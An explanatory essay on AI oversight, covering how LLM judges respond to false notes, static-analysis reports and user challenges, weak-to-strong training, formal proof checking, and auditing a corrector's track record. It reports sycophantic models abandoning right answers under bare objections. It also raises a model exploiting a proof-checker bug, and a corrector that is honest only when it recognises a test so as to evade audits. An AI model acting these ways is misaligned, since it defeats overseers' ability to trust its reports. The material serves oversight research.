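The Claude judges abandoned correct verdicts slightly more often in runs where they took more steps, so more checking did not prevent this. This may be because difficult runs lead to both more steps and more doubt.

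In a separate test, the wording of a note made a large difference to which types of error Sonnet marked in a failed run. A note asserting that the run contained every type on the list moved Sonnet 46 to 65% of the way from its original answer to marking them all. A note asking it to check for the same errors moved it only 22 to 24% of the way. The test did not establish which of the added marks were wrong, but a developer who has to pass on an earlier opinion would be wise to phrase it as something to check.

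### What it costs to ignore the note

The obvious remedy is to tell the judge to disregard other people's verdicts. Brown and colleagues tried this and three other remedies on Sonnet. (The baseline rates differ from those above, so the rows below are comparable only with one another.)

| | Right verdicts given up | Wrong verdicts repaired |
|---|---|---|
| **No remedy** | 18% | 30% |
| **Instruction to distrust earlier verdicts** | 5% | 12% |
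| **Advice distilled from the judge's past runs** | 8% | 13% |
| **Requirement to cite evidence for each criterion** | 16% | 19% |
| **Second pass that overturns unsupported failures** | 16% | 29% |

The instruction prevented most of the harm, but it also removed more than half of the repairs. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the instruction helps overall only when fewer than about 42% of the claims that contradict the judge are right. For the overseer who errs 30% of the time, 77 of every 100 corrections are right, and the instruction would save three right verdicts and lose 14 repairs. For the overseer who errs 5% of the time, 30 of every 100 are right, and it would save nine right verdicts and lose five repairs. The instruction's author also knew what kind of false claim to expect, so the instruction may work less well against other kinds.

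Some of the lost repairs had not depended on good judgement. The panel of models found that in 29% of the repairs, the judge had adopted the note's verdict, which happened to be right. In 38% it had reread evidence it already had, and in 33% it had made a new check. In one of the cases with a new check, an agent claimed that a film director's published list of favourites included *Fanny and Alexander*. The web page was blocked, and without the note the judge accepted the claim as plausible. When given a note that the run had failed, the judge found an archived copy of the list, which did not include the film.

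Brown and colleagues recommend that a judge credit an earlier claim only when its own investigation confirms it. This is good advice when the judge can check the claim by querying a database. If it can't check, a judge following this policy would ignore any evidence from the source's track record.

### Assurances and warnings from a software tool

Static analysis tools examine a program without running it and report, for example, that the program never checks a number before using it. Unlike the expert's note, such a report names a place in the code that a judge can check. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied how language models use these reports when they audit code for security holes. They took pairs of C and C++ functions from real projects, each pair a vulnerable function and its repaired version, and wrote their own analyser so they would know which reports were true. A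 false assurance was a report that the vulnerable function already contained the missing check, and a false warning was a report that the repaired function still lacked it. Anyone could refute either by reading the function. For example, one assurance placed the check on line 12, which contained only an instruction to return −1.

DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the holes when given true reports and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False warnings did no harm. The model correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions when given false warnings, compared with 67% when given true reports. Liu and Gao then registered a prediction and tested seven more models. False assurances significantly reduced the share of holes found by four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False warnings did not significantly lower the accuracy of any model in the study.

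The models' answers suggest this happened because a false warning that a check was missing sent the model to the named line, where it found the check, while a false assurance that the check was there gave it a reason to move on. The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances. When asked in a separate request to verify each claim, it refuted 79% of the warnings and 76% of the assurances, so it could catch most false assurances but usually did not look unless asked.

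In those separate checks it also rejected 45% of the true warnings, compared with 2% of the true assurances. Some of its apparent care in checking warnings may therefore be a general tendency to dismiss them. An overseer meant to prevent unsafe approvals should do the opposite and accept warnings more readily than assurances.

The judges with tools seem to contradict this result. On four of the five sets of tasks, a false note saying that a run had failed overturned more correct verdicts than a false note saying that it had succeeded (50% against 18% on file-handling tasks). This is probably because those notes named no particular fault. A judge told only that something is wrong with a long piece of work can nearly always find something debatable, but it can quickly check whether a warning about a specific line is right.

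### Judging first and checking separately

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of making the models more careful. The most promising at first was to present each assurance as a claim still to be verified. This raised the share of holes the models found despite false assurances from 64% to 82%. On new functions, the same wording raised it only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Some of the first gain was luck, because Liu and Gao had chosen the best of several wordings using the same functions on which they measured the gain. Printing the cited line next to the assurance did not help, even though the line plainly contradicted the assurance.

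The model did about five points better against false assurances when it had to commit to a verdict before seeing the reports. This was the only method that made true reports noticeably useful. The same remedy has had mixed results in people.

Checking in a separate step worked better. In the first request, the model compared every claim with the code and quoted the deciding line. In the second, it gave its verdict after being shown the refuted claims, labeled as contradicted by the code. On 300 new pairs, the DeepSeek model found 66% of the holes despite false assurances, up from 54%, and did no worse when the reports were true. Alibaba's qwen-plus improved from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. In earlier trials, deleting the refuted claims helped only about half as much as showing them with that label. The extra step doubles the number of requests, but it makes the model do a task that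 it is good at and otherwise skips.

### Yielding and learning

A correction can also come as a challenge after the judge has given its verdict. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six models, all now well behind the best, whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. After every verdict, the user replied, "I think you're wrong", stated the opposite view and asked the model to reconsider, but gave no reason.

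The models went from right to wrong in 19.4% of trials and from wrong to right in 6.1%. That implies a drop in accuracy of about 13 points, but Jittham's accuracy figures fall by only 6.3 points, from 60.4% to 54.2%. If the first two percentages are correct, the models abandoned right answers at about twice the rate of wrong ones. If the accuracy figures and the overall rate of changes are correct instead, they abandoned about 26% of their right answers and 24% of their wrong ones. Either way, a changed answer was not evidence that the user was right. Just asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of verdicts.

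A model yields if it changes its verdict merely because somebody objected, and learns if the objection leads it to evidence for the new verdict, as the archived list of films did. The two look alike in a single case, but a developer can separate them by challenging right and wrong verdicts in the same words. A model that learns will change its wrong verdicts much more often than its right ones. The developer can also compare a bare objection with one that points to evidence, since only the second offers anything to learn from. Hotel reviews are a hard test because the model has nothing to look up and people do little better than chance. Since the models' first verdicts were 60% accurate, deferring to a challenger with a good record would have been sensible, but they had no information about the user's record.

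### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Disagreements between a weak overseer and a stronger model also arise in training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by training a strong model on labels from a weak one. When the strong model disagrees with a label, ordinary training pushes it towards the label, whether or not the label is correct. The hope is that the strong model will learn the task without learning the weak model's mistakes.

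"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" measures success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers. Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when it trains on correct labels and 75% when it trains on the weak model's labels. The strong model has then recovered 15 points of a 30-point gap, or half.

To keep the strong model from copying mistakes, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. The usual penalty grows as the model's answer moves away from the weak label. The added one grows as the model's answer moves away from whichever side the model itself already favours. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the work on open models, gives a formula that amounts to

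loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, s).

Here f is the probability the strong model assigns to "yes", and w is the probability the weak model assigns to it. The strong model's own verdict, s, is 1 if f is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a probability fits a target, and α sets the weight given to s.

The formula has the same effect as training on a blended target, (1 − α)w + αs. Suppose the strong model gives "yes" a probability of 95% and the weak label gives it only 20%. Ordinary training pulls the strong model towards 20%. With α at 0.5, the target is 60%, so the strong model still answers "yes", but with less confidence. With α at 0.2, the target is 36%, and the strong model would eventually switch to "no" if this were the only item. At that setting, the weak label can reverse the strong model's answer only if it gives the opposite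 answer a probability above 62.5%. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) describes α as rising gradually from zero, so that the strong model relies on the labels early in training and more on its own predictions later.

On 22 language tasks, with GPT‑4 as the strong model and a supervisor at about the level of GPT‑2, the method raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The strong model agreed with its supervisor less often, mainly because it copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. For small strong models the method did slightly worse than ordinary training, as expected, because the answers of a model barely better than its supervisor are only slightly more reliable than the supervisor's. No method that Burns and colleagues tried worked in every setting. Ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap in predicting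 which ChatGPT replies people prefer, the task closest to what human raters do.

### When confidence reinforces an error

The added term rewards the strong model for confidence, whether or not it is right. If the strong model is confidently wrong and the weak model is undecided at 50%, an α of 0.5 sets the target at 75% for the wrong answer. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) proposes a measure that identifies these cases, where the only sign of the error is the weak model's uncertainty. Weak labels can also be confidently wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that such labels can make training fail completely when the data differ from what the weak model learned on, and treats the problem as deciding which labels to trust.

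The large gains of 2023 have also been hard to repeat with smaller models. EleutherAI trained an eight-billion-parameter model on labels from a half-billion-parameter model. The added term helped on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average gain could be due to chance. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reported a slight improvement. Both results are consistent with those of Burns and colleagues, who saw the largest effect where the gap between the models was widest.

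EleutherAI also retrained the strong model on its own improved labels, which brought no consistent benefit. Repeating this many times would probably push the model toward whatever answer comes most naturally to it, even one unrelated to the task. Burns and colleagues point out that their strong models had already been trained on a great deal of human writing about tasks that people do well, so the models' disagreements with the labels may have been unusually trustworthy. On a task that no person can do, a developer would need a better source of truth to check whether the strong model's confidence deserves the weight given to it.

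### A weak critic can still help

A weaker model that can't reliably judge whether an answer is correct may still notice that it ignores a condition in the question. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had a strong model answer a question, a weak model criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it. On competition mathematics, the weak model solved only 40% of the problems by itself, yet its critiques raised the strong model's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of only two problems out of 60. With another pair of models, the score on a test of following detailed instructions rose from 61.6% to 72.1%.

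Jin and colleagues tested how much the quality of a critique matters by reusing critiques whose effects they already knew. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts was right.

| Critique given to the strong model | Science questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 74.7% | 72.3% |
| **The weak model's critique of that answer** | 77.3% | 84.6% |
| **One that had turned a wrong answer right** | 80.3% | 86.0% |
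| **One that had turned a right answer wrong** | 68.2% | 81.6% |

Compared with no critique, misleading critiques made the strong model do worse on the science questions but better on instructions. This suggests that much of the gain on instructions came from having a second try. Jin and colleagues did not test revision without a critique, so they can't separate the effect of the second try from that of the critique.

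They then trained the strong model to answer as it would after a useful critique. To avoid teaching it bad advice, they kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct according to the reference answer. The training therefore relied on reference answers as well as the weak model, and a developer without them could not apply the same filter. Average accuracy on instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell to 39.3% after the last round.

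## Checking a correction and measuring the corrector's record

Jin and colleagues could filter out bad critiques because they had the right answers. An overseer in practice doesn't have them, but can sometimes check the correction directly. When nobody can check it in time, the overseer can still look at how the corrector's earlier disputes turned out.

### Corrections that need no trust

An overseer doesn't have to take a correction on trust if it comes with evidence the overseer can check. A critic who says a program is faulty can supply an input that makes it fail, like the file in /safedir2. A critic of a general claim can give a counterexample, such as 9 for the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime. A critic of a factual statement can quote a source, and the overseer then has to confirm that the source contains those words and that the surrounding text doesn't change their meaning.

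A test can prove that a program is faulty by finding one input on which it fails, but passing tests usually can't prove that the program is correct, because it may still fail on an untested input. An overseer can therefore often verify a correction that says an approved program is faulty, but can seldom verify one that says a rejected program is fine. The main exception is a correction backed by a proof, which covers every case. Checking a long proof used to take experts months or years, but a computer can do it if somebody writes the proof in a formal language.

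### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and it takes up more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. No overseer could read that much. But the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. A day later, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

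1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

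Software can settle everything on this list except whether the formal statement says what mathematicians mean. That takes people who know the subject.

A small slip can change what a formal statement means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This slip does little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If somebody accidentally limited the theorem to exponents divisible by four, Lean would rightly accept Fermat's seventeenth-century argument, and a careless reader might believe that Lean had verified the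 whole theorem. A statement's name can also mislead. According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, it is very easy to define some other complicated statement and call it TheRiemannHypothesis.

Papers and their code don't always match. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 theorems in them that came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of the papers concerns Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result that appears in the paper as a corollary.

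Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. Axiom, an AI company, produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of those definitions carefully. The author considers the proof's success the strongest evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable, since a mistake in the list of groups would probably make the theorem false, but it is weaker than the assurance experts can give about a short statement in Mathlib.

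The kernel can have bugs, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner describes the worry that a model might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though he has never seen one try without being explicitly asked (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). He wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false result, and the Lean community ran it on the Riemann proof. The checkers read an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them.

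A person has to answer the same kind of question about simpler checks. A failing test proves only that the program fails that test. If the test requires the program to reject empty files, but the user wants to open them, the program should fail the test. So when a corrector writes both the objection and the test, the overseer should read the test to see what it requires before counting the failure against the program.

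### When a check is worth its cost

With p (the chance that a correction is right), B and C as in the cost threshold, refusing a correction unchecked loses pB on average, and accepting it unchecked loses (1 − p)C. By the earlier rule, a conclusive check is therefore worth doing if

cost of the check < the smaller of pB and (1 − p)C.

Suppose that accepting a wrong correction or rejecting a right one wastes an hour. The table shows the most time an overseer should spend on a conclusive check, and on a partial check that confirms 80% of right corrections and 5% of wrong ones.

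| Chance that the correction is right | Best decision without a check | Conclusive check worth up to | Partial check worth up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| **30%** | Refuse | 18 minutes | 12 minutes |
| **50%** | Either | 30 minutes | 22 minutes |
| **77%** | Accept | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |
| **95%** | Accept | 3 minutes | Nothing |

A conclusive check is most useful when the overseer is undecided. The partial check is useless when the correction is already 95% likely to be right, because a correction that failed it would still be 80% likely to be right, and the overseer would accept it anyway. Before starting any check, an overseer can ask which result would change the decision, since the check can't help with that decision if none would.

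Each check also adds to what the overseer knows about the corrector, a benefit these figures don't include. A few corrections are therefore worth checking at random, even when a check takes more effort than the single decision justifies.

### Auditing the corrector

Goldman thought that a track record might be a novice's best evidence about an expert. A busy AI corrector can build up a long one within days, provided that somebody finds out who was right. An audit could work like this:

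1. The overseer writes down a verdict before seeing the correction.
2. The overseer saves the correction along with its date, its subject, the version of the model and the model's instructions.
3. An auditor picks disputes at random, whether or not the overseer accepted the correction.
4. The auditor establishes the right answer without relying on the corrector. This might mean running a test, waiting for events, or asking experts who don't know which side gave which verdict.
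5. The auditor counts how often the corrector was right.

Picking at random avoids the bias in the surgical records, where the specialist's verdict could influence which cases anyone checked. Getting an independent answer avoids treating the specialist's reading as the truth. The auditor should also examine some items on which the corrector raised no objection, because the errors it missed won't be among the disputes.

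Suppose the corrector was right in 170 of 200 disputes. The estimate is 85%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.05,

or 5 percentage points either way. An overseer who needs to be 75% sure can accept such corrections, and one who needs to be 95% sure should check them individually or refuse them. For an overseer whose threshold is 85%, the audit has settled nothing. Halving the margin would take four times as many disputes, or 800.

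If a wrong correction could do great harm, the overseer needs to know that errors are rare. A corrector that is wrong 5% of the time has a just under 5% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of getting 59 corrections in a row right. So if all 59 corrections in an audit are right, the overseer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. An audit that allows one mistake needs 93 corrections to give the same assurance. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, the overseer needs 299 corrections without a mistake.

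These calculations assume that the disputes are a random sample and that one result doesn't predict another. If a corrector finds the same bug in 59 copies of a program, that is closer to passing one test than 59.

### Why one overall figure can mislead

A corrector can be right in 85% of its corrections overall and still be wrong nearly every time it makes one particular kind. In this invented record, a corrector disputed an overseer's verdicts on 200 programs.

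| | "You approved this, but it is faulty" | "You rejected this, but it is fine" | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary bugs** | 96 of 100 right | 45 of 50 right | 141 of 150 (94%) |
| **Security holes** | 27 of 30 right | 2 of 20 right | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| **Both subjects** | 123 of 130 (95%) | 47 of 70 (67%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |

When the overseer rejects a program as insecure and the corrector calls it fine, the corrector is right only 10% of the time. But it is right in 58% of all its security corrections, and in 67% of all corrections that say "this is fine". Both figures are above 50%, so if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an overseer using either figure would accept the corrections and reopen 18 security holes to clear two sound programs. The overseer has to sort the record by both subject and direction to see the problem. Similarly, in Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet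 was usually wrong when it approved a household robot's plan that people had refused.

Keeping a separate record for each kind of dispute leaves fewer cases in each record, so the accuracy estimates are less precise. If the corrector was right in 2 of 20 disputes, the 95% interval for its accuracy is about 1% to 32%, which is low enough to justify refusing its corrections. If it was right in 27 of 30, the interval is 73% to 98%, which wouldn't satisfy an overseer who needs to be 90% sure. The auditor can check more disputes of a rare but dangerous kind, but should choose the categories in advance, because someone who divides 200 disputes into 40 categories afterwards will find a few that look very bad by chance.

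### Measuring how the overseer responds

A corrector's record doesn't show whether the overseer makes good use of it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the overseer switched to the right answer, out of all cases where the first verdict was wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the overseer kept the right answer, out of all cases where the first verdict was right and the advice was wrong.

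An overseer who always responded well would score 100% on both. In the next example, two overseers each judge 100 items and receive advice that is right on 80 of them. One considers the advice, and the other ignores all of it.

| | Overseer who considers advice | Overseer who ignores advice |
|---|---|---|
| **First verdict wrong, advice right** | Switches on 12 of 20 | Switches on 0 of 8 |
| **First verdict right, advice wrong** | Keeps the verdict on 7 of 10 | Keeps the verdict on 7 of 7 |
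| **Relative AI reliance** | 60% | 0% |
| **Relative self-reliance** | 70% | 100% |
| **Final verdict right where the advice was right** | 72 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| **Final verdict right where the advice was wrong** | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

The overseers in the bottom two rows have equally accurate final verdicts. The one who considers advice started with 70 right verdicts, repaired 12 errors and lost three right verdicts. The other started with 79 and changed nothing. The first has to get better at recognising bad advice, while the second has to start considering advice. A researcher can tell them apart only by their first verdicts, which is why Schemmer and colleagues require people to answer before they see the advice. The measures leave out every item on which the first verdict and the advice agree, because nobody can tell from those whether the person relied on the advice.

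Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 online workers, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. Some workers saw only its verdict, and others also saw which words had influenced it.

| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict only** | 29.6% | 71.9% |
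| **Verdict and highlighted words** | 38.9% | 69.5% |

The two measures together suggest that workers who saw only the verdict could not recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that they could. These workers switched on 29.6% of right corrections and 28.1% of wrong ones (100% minus 71.9%), so their decisions to switch had almost nothing to do with whether the AI was right. With highlighted words, the rates were 38.9% and 30.5%, a modest sign that workers could tell right corrections from wrong ones, although the increase in relative AI reliance was only just statistically significant.

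Adding the two measures gives a simple combined score. A total of 100% means that the overseer is equally likely to accept right and wrong corrections, however stubborn or compliant they are. In the example, the overseer who considers advice scores 130%, and the one who ignores it scores 100%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes how often people follow a recommendation from how well they tell situations apart, and estimates the loss from each. There is no general standard for a good score, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reports that research on whether such measures are valid across fields is still limited.

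### Training a model to hand over decisions

A developer with enough past disputes can train a model to decide who should judge each item. Computer scientists call this learning to defer, but "defer" here means handing the decision to someone else, a form of routing. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) introduced the method. Its model either answers or passes the item to a person and uses that person's answer.

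Earlier methods gave the model a fixed penalty for each item it passed, so it passed whenever its confidence was too low. Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with the error of the person who would decide that item instead. For example, a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment should answer despite its low confidence if the doctor is even worse at it. If the doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, the model should probably pass fewer of that group's cases.

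Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe the two functions that training has to produce. A classifier gives an answer, and a rejector decides whether to use that answer or the person's. If all errors are equally bad, the aim is to minimise

share of items the model keeps and gets wrong + share of items it passes and the person gets wrong.

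The best rule passes an item to the person whenever they are at least as likely as the classifier to be right about it. It is hard to train a model to minimise the number of errors directly, so Mozannar and Sontag treat "pass" as one more possible answer. Training rewards the model for the right answer on every item, and also for "pass" on items where the person's recorded verdict was right. They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the best rule.

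Training both functions together matters most when the model is limited. Suppose a small model can learn to judge either Python or C programs perfectly, but can only guess on the other language. Of 100 programs, 60 are in Python and 40 in C, and the human reviewer is perfect on Python but guesses on C. A model trained only for its own accuracy would learn Python, because more of the programs are in Python. Both the model and the reviewer would then be guessing on C, so the pair would get about 80 programs right. A model trained together with the rejector would learn C and pass the Python programs to the reviewer, and the pair would get all 100 right.

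The training data must include the right answer and a human verdict for each item. Peng and colleagues proved that confidence alone can't replace this kind of joint record. Madras and colleagues had trouble obtaining real decisions, so they simulated the people with other models, which they gave extra information. The simulated people had fixed habits, and their method assumes that real people do too.

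That assumption fails when the model's help changes how people judge. Suppose that on one kind of item the model is right 65% of the time and people working alone are right 70% of the time. The rejector learns to pass these items to people. The developer then starts showing people the model's answer and reasoning, and their accuracy on these items falls to 60%. The model should now keep the items, but the rejector still passes them on because it was trained on verdicts from people who worked alone. Jain and colleagues criticise standard learning to defer for treating people as static, since the effect of help in their own study changed as raters gained practice. A developer can reduce the problem by collecting human verdicts under the conditions in which people will work, and by repeating the training. The developer should also send people a random sample of the items that the model would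 normally keep. Otherwise, the developer won't find out when people have become better at them.

### Where the record stops being reliable

An audit covers only disputes that somebody could eventually settle, and those are probably easier than the rest. Tests with known answers have the same limitation. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty candidate tests and kept eight, requiring among other things that at least 90% of the reference answers be correct. An answer key that is 90% accurate can still distort the results. On yes-or-no questions, a corrector that is right 95% of the time would score only 86% against such a key, if its errors are independent of the key's.

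An auditor can sort disputes by how long they took to settle and check whether the corrector was less accurate in the longer ones. If it was right in 95% of disputes that took a minute and 70% of those that took a day, the overseer shouldn't assume the average of 85% applies to a dispute that nobody has managed to settle. Level accuracy would be mildly reassuring.

Records also go out of date. A model needs a new audit whenever its version or instructions change. As the earlier example of two overseers showed, the same corrector's objections are also right less often when the overseer makes fewer errors, so an overseer who has improved a lot and still relies on the old record will accept too many corrections.

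The most serious problem is that a corrector may be honest only when it recognises a test. Even 299 right corrections out of 299 would then be no evidence about its ordinary work. Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by using real disputes and choosing which ones to examine only after the corrector has answered. But a capable corrector may be able to predict which disputes anyone will ever settle, and could be honest about those and misleading about the rest. No sample of settled disputes would expose it. A failing input or a formal proof avoids this weakness because its validity doesn't depend on how the corrector behaves elsewhere.
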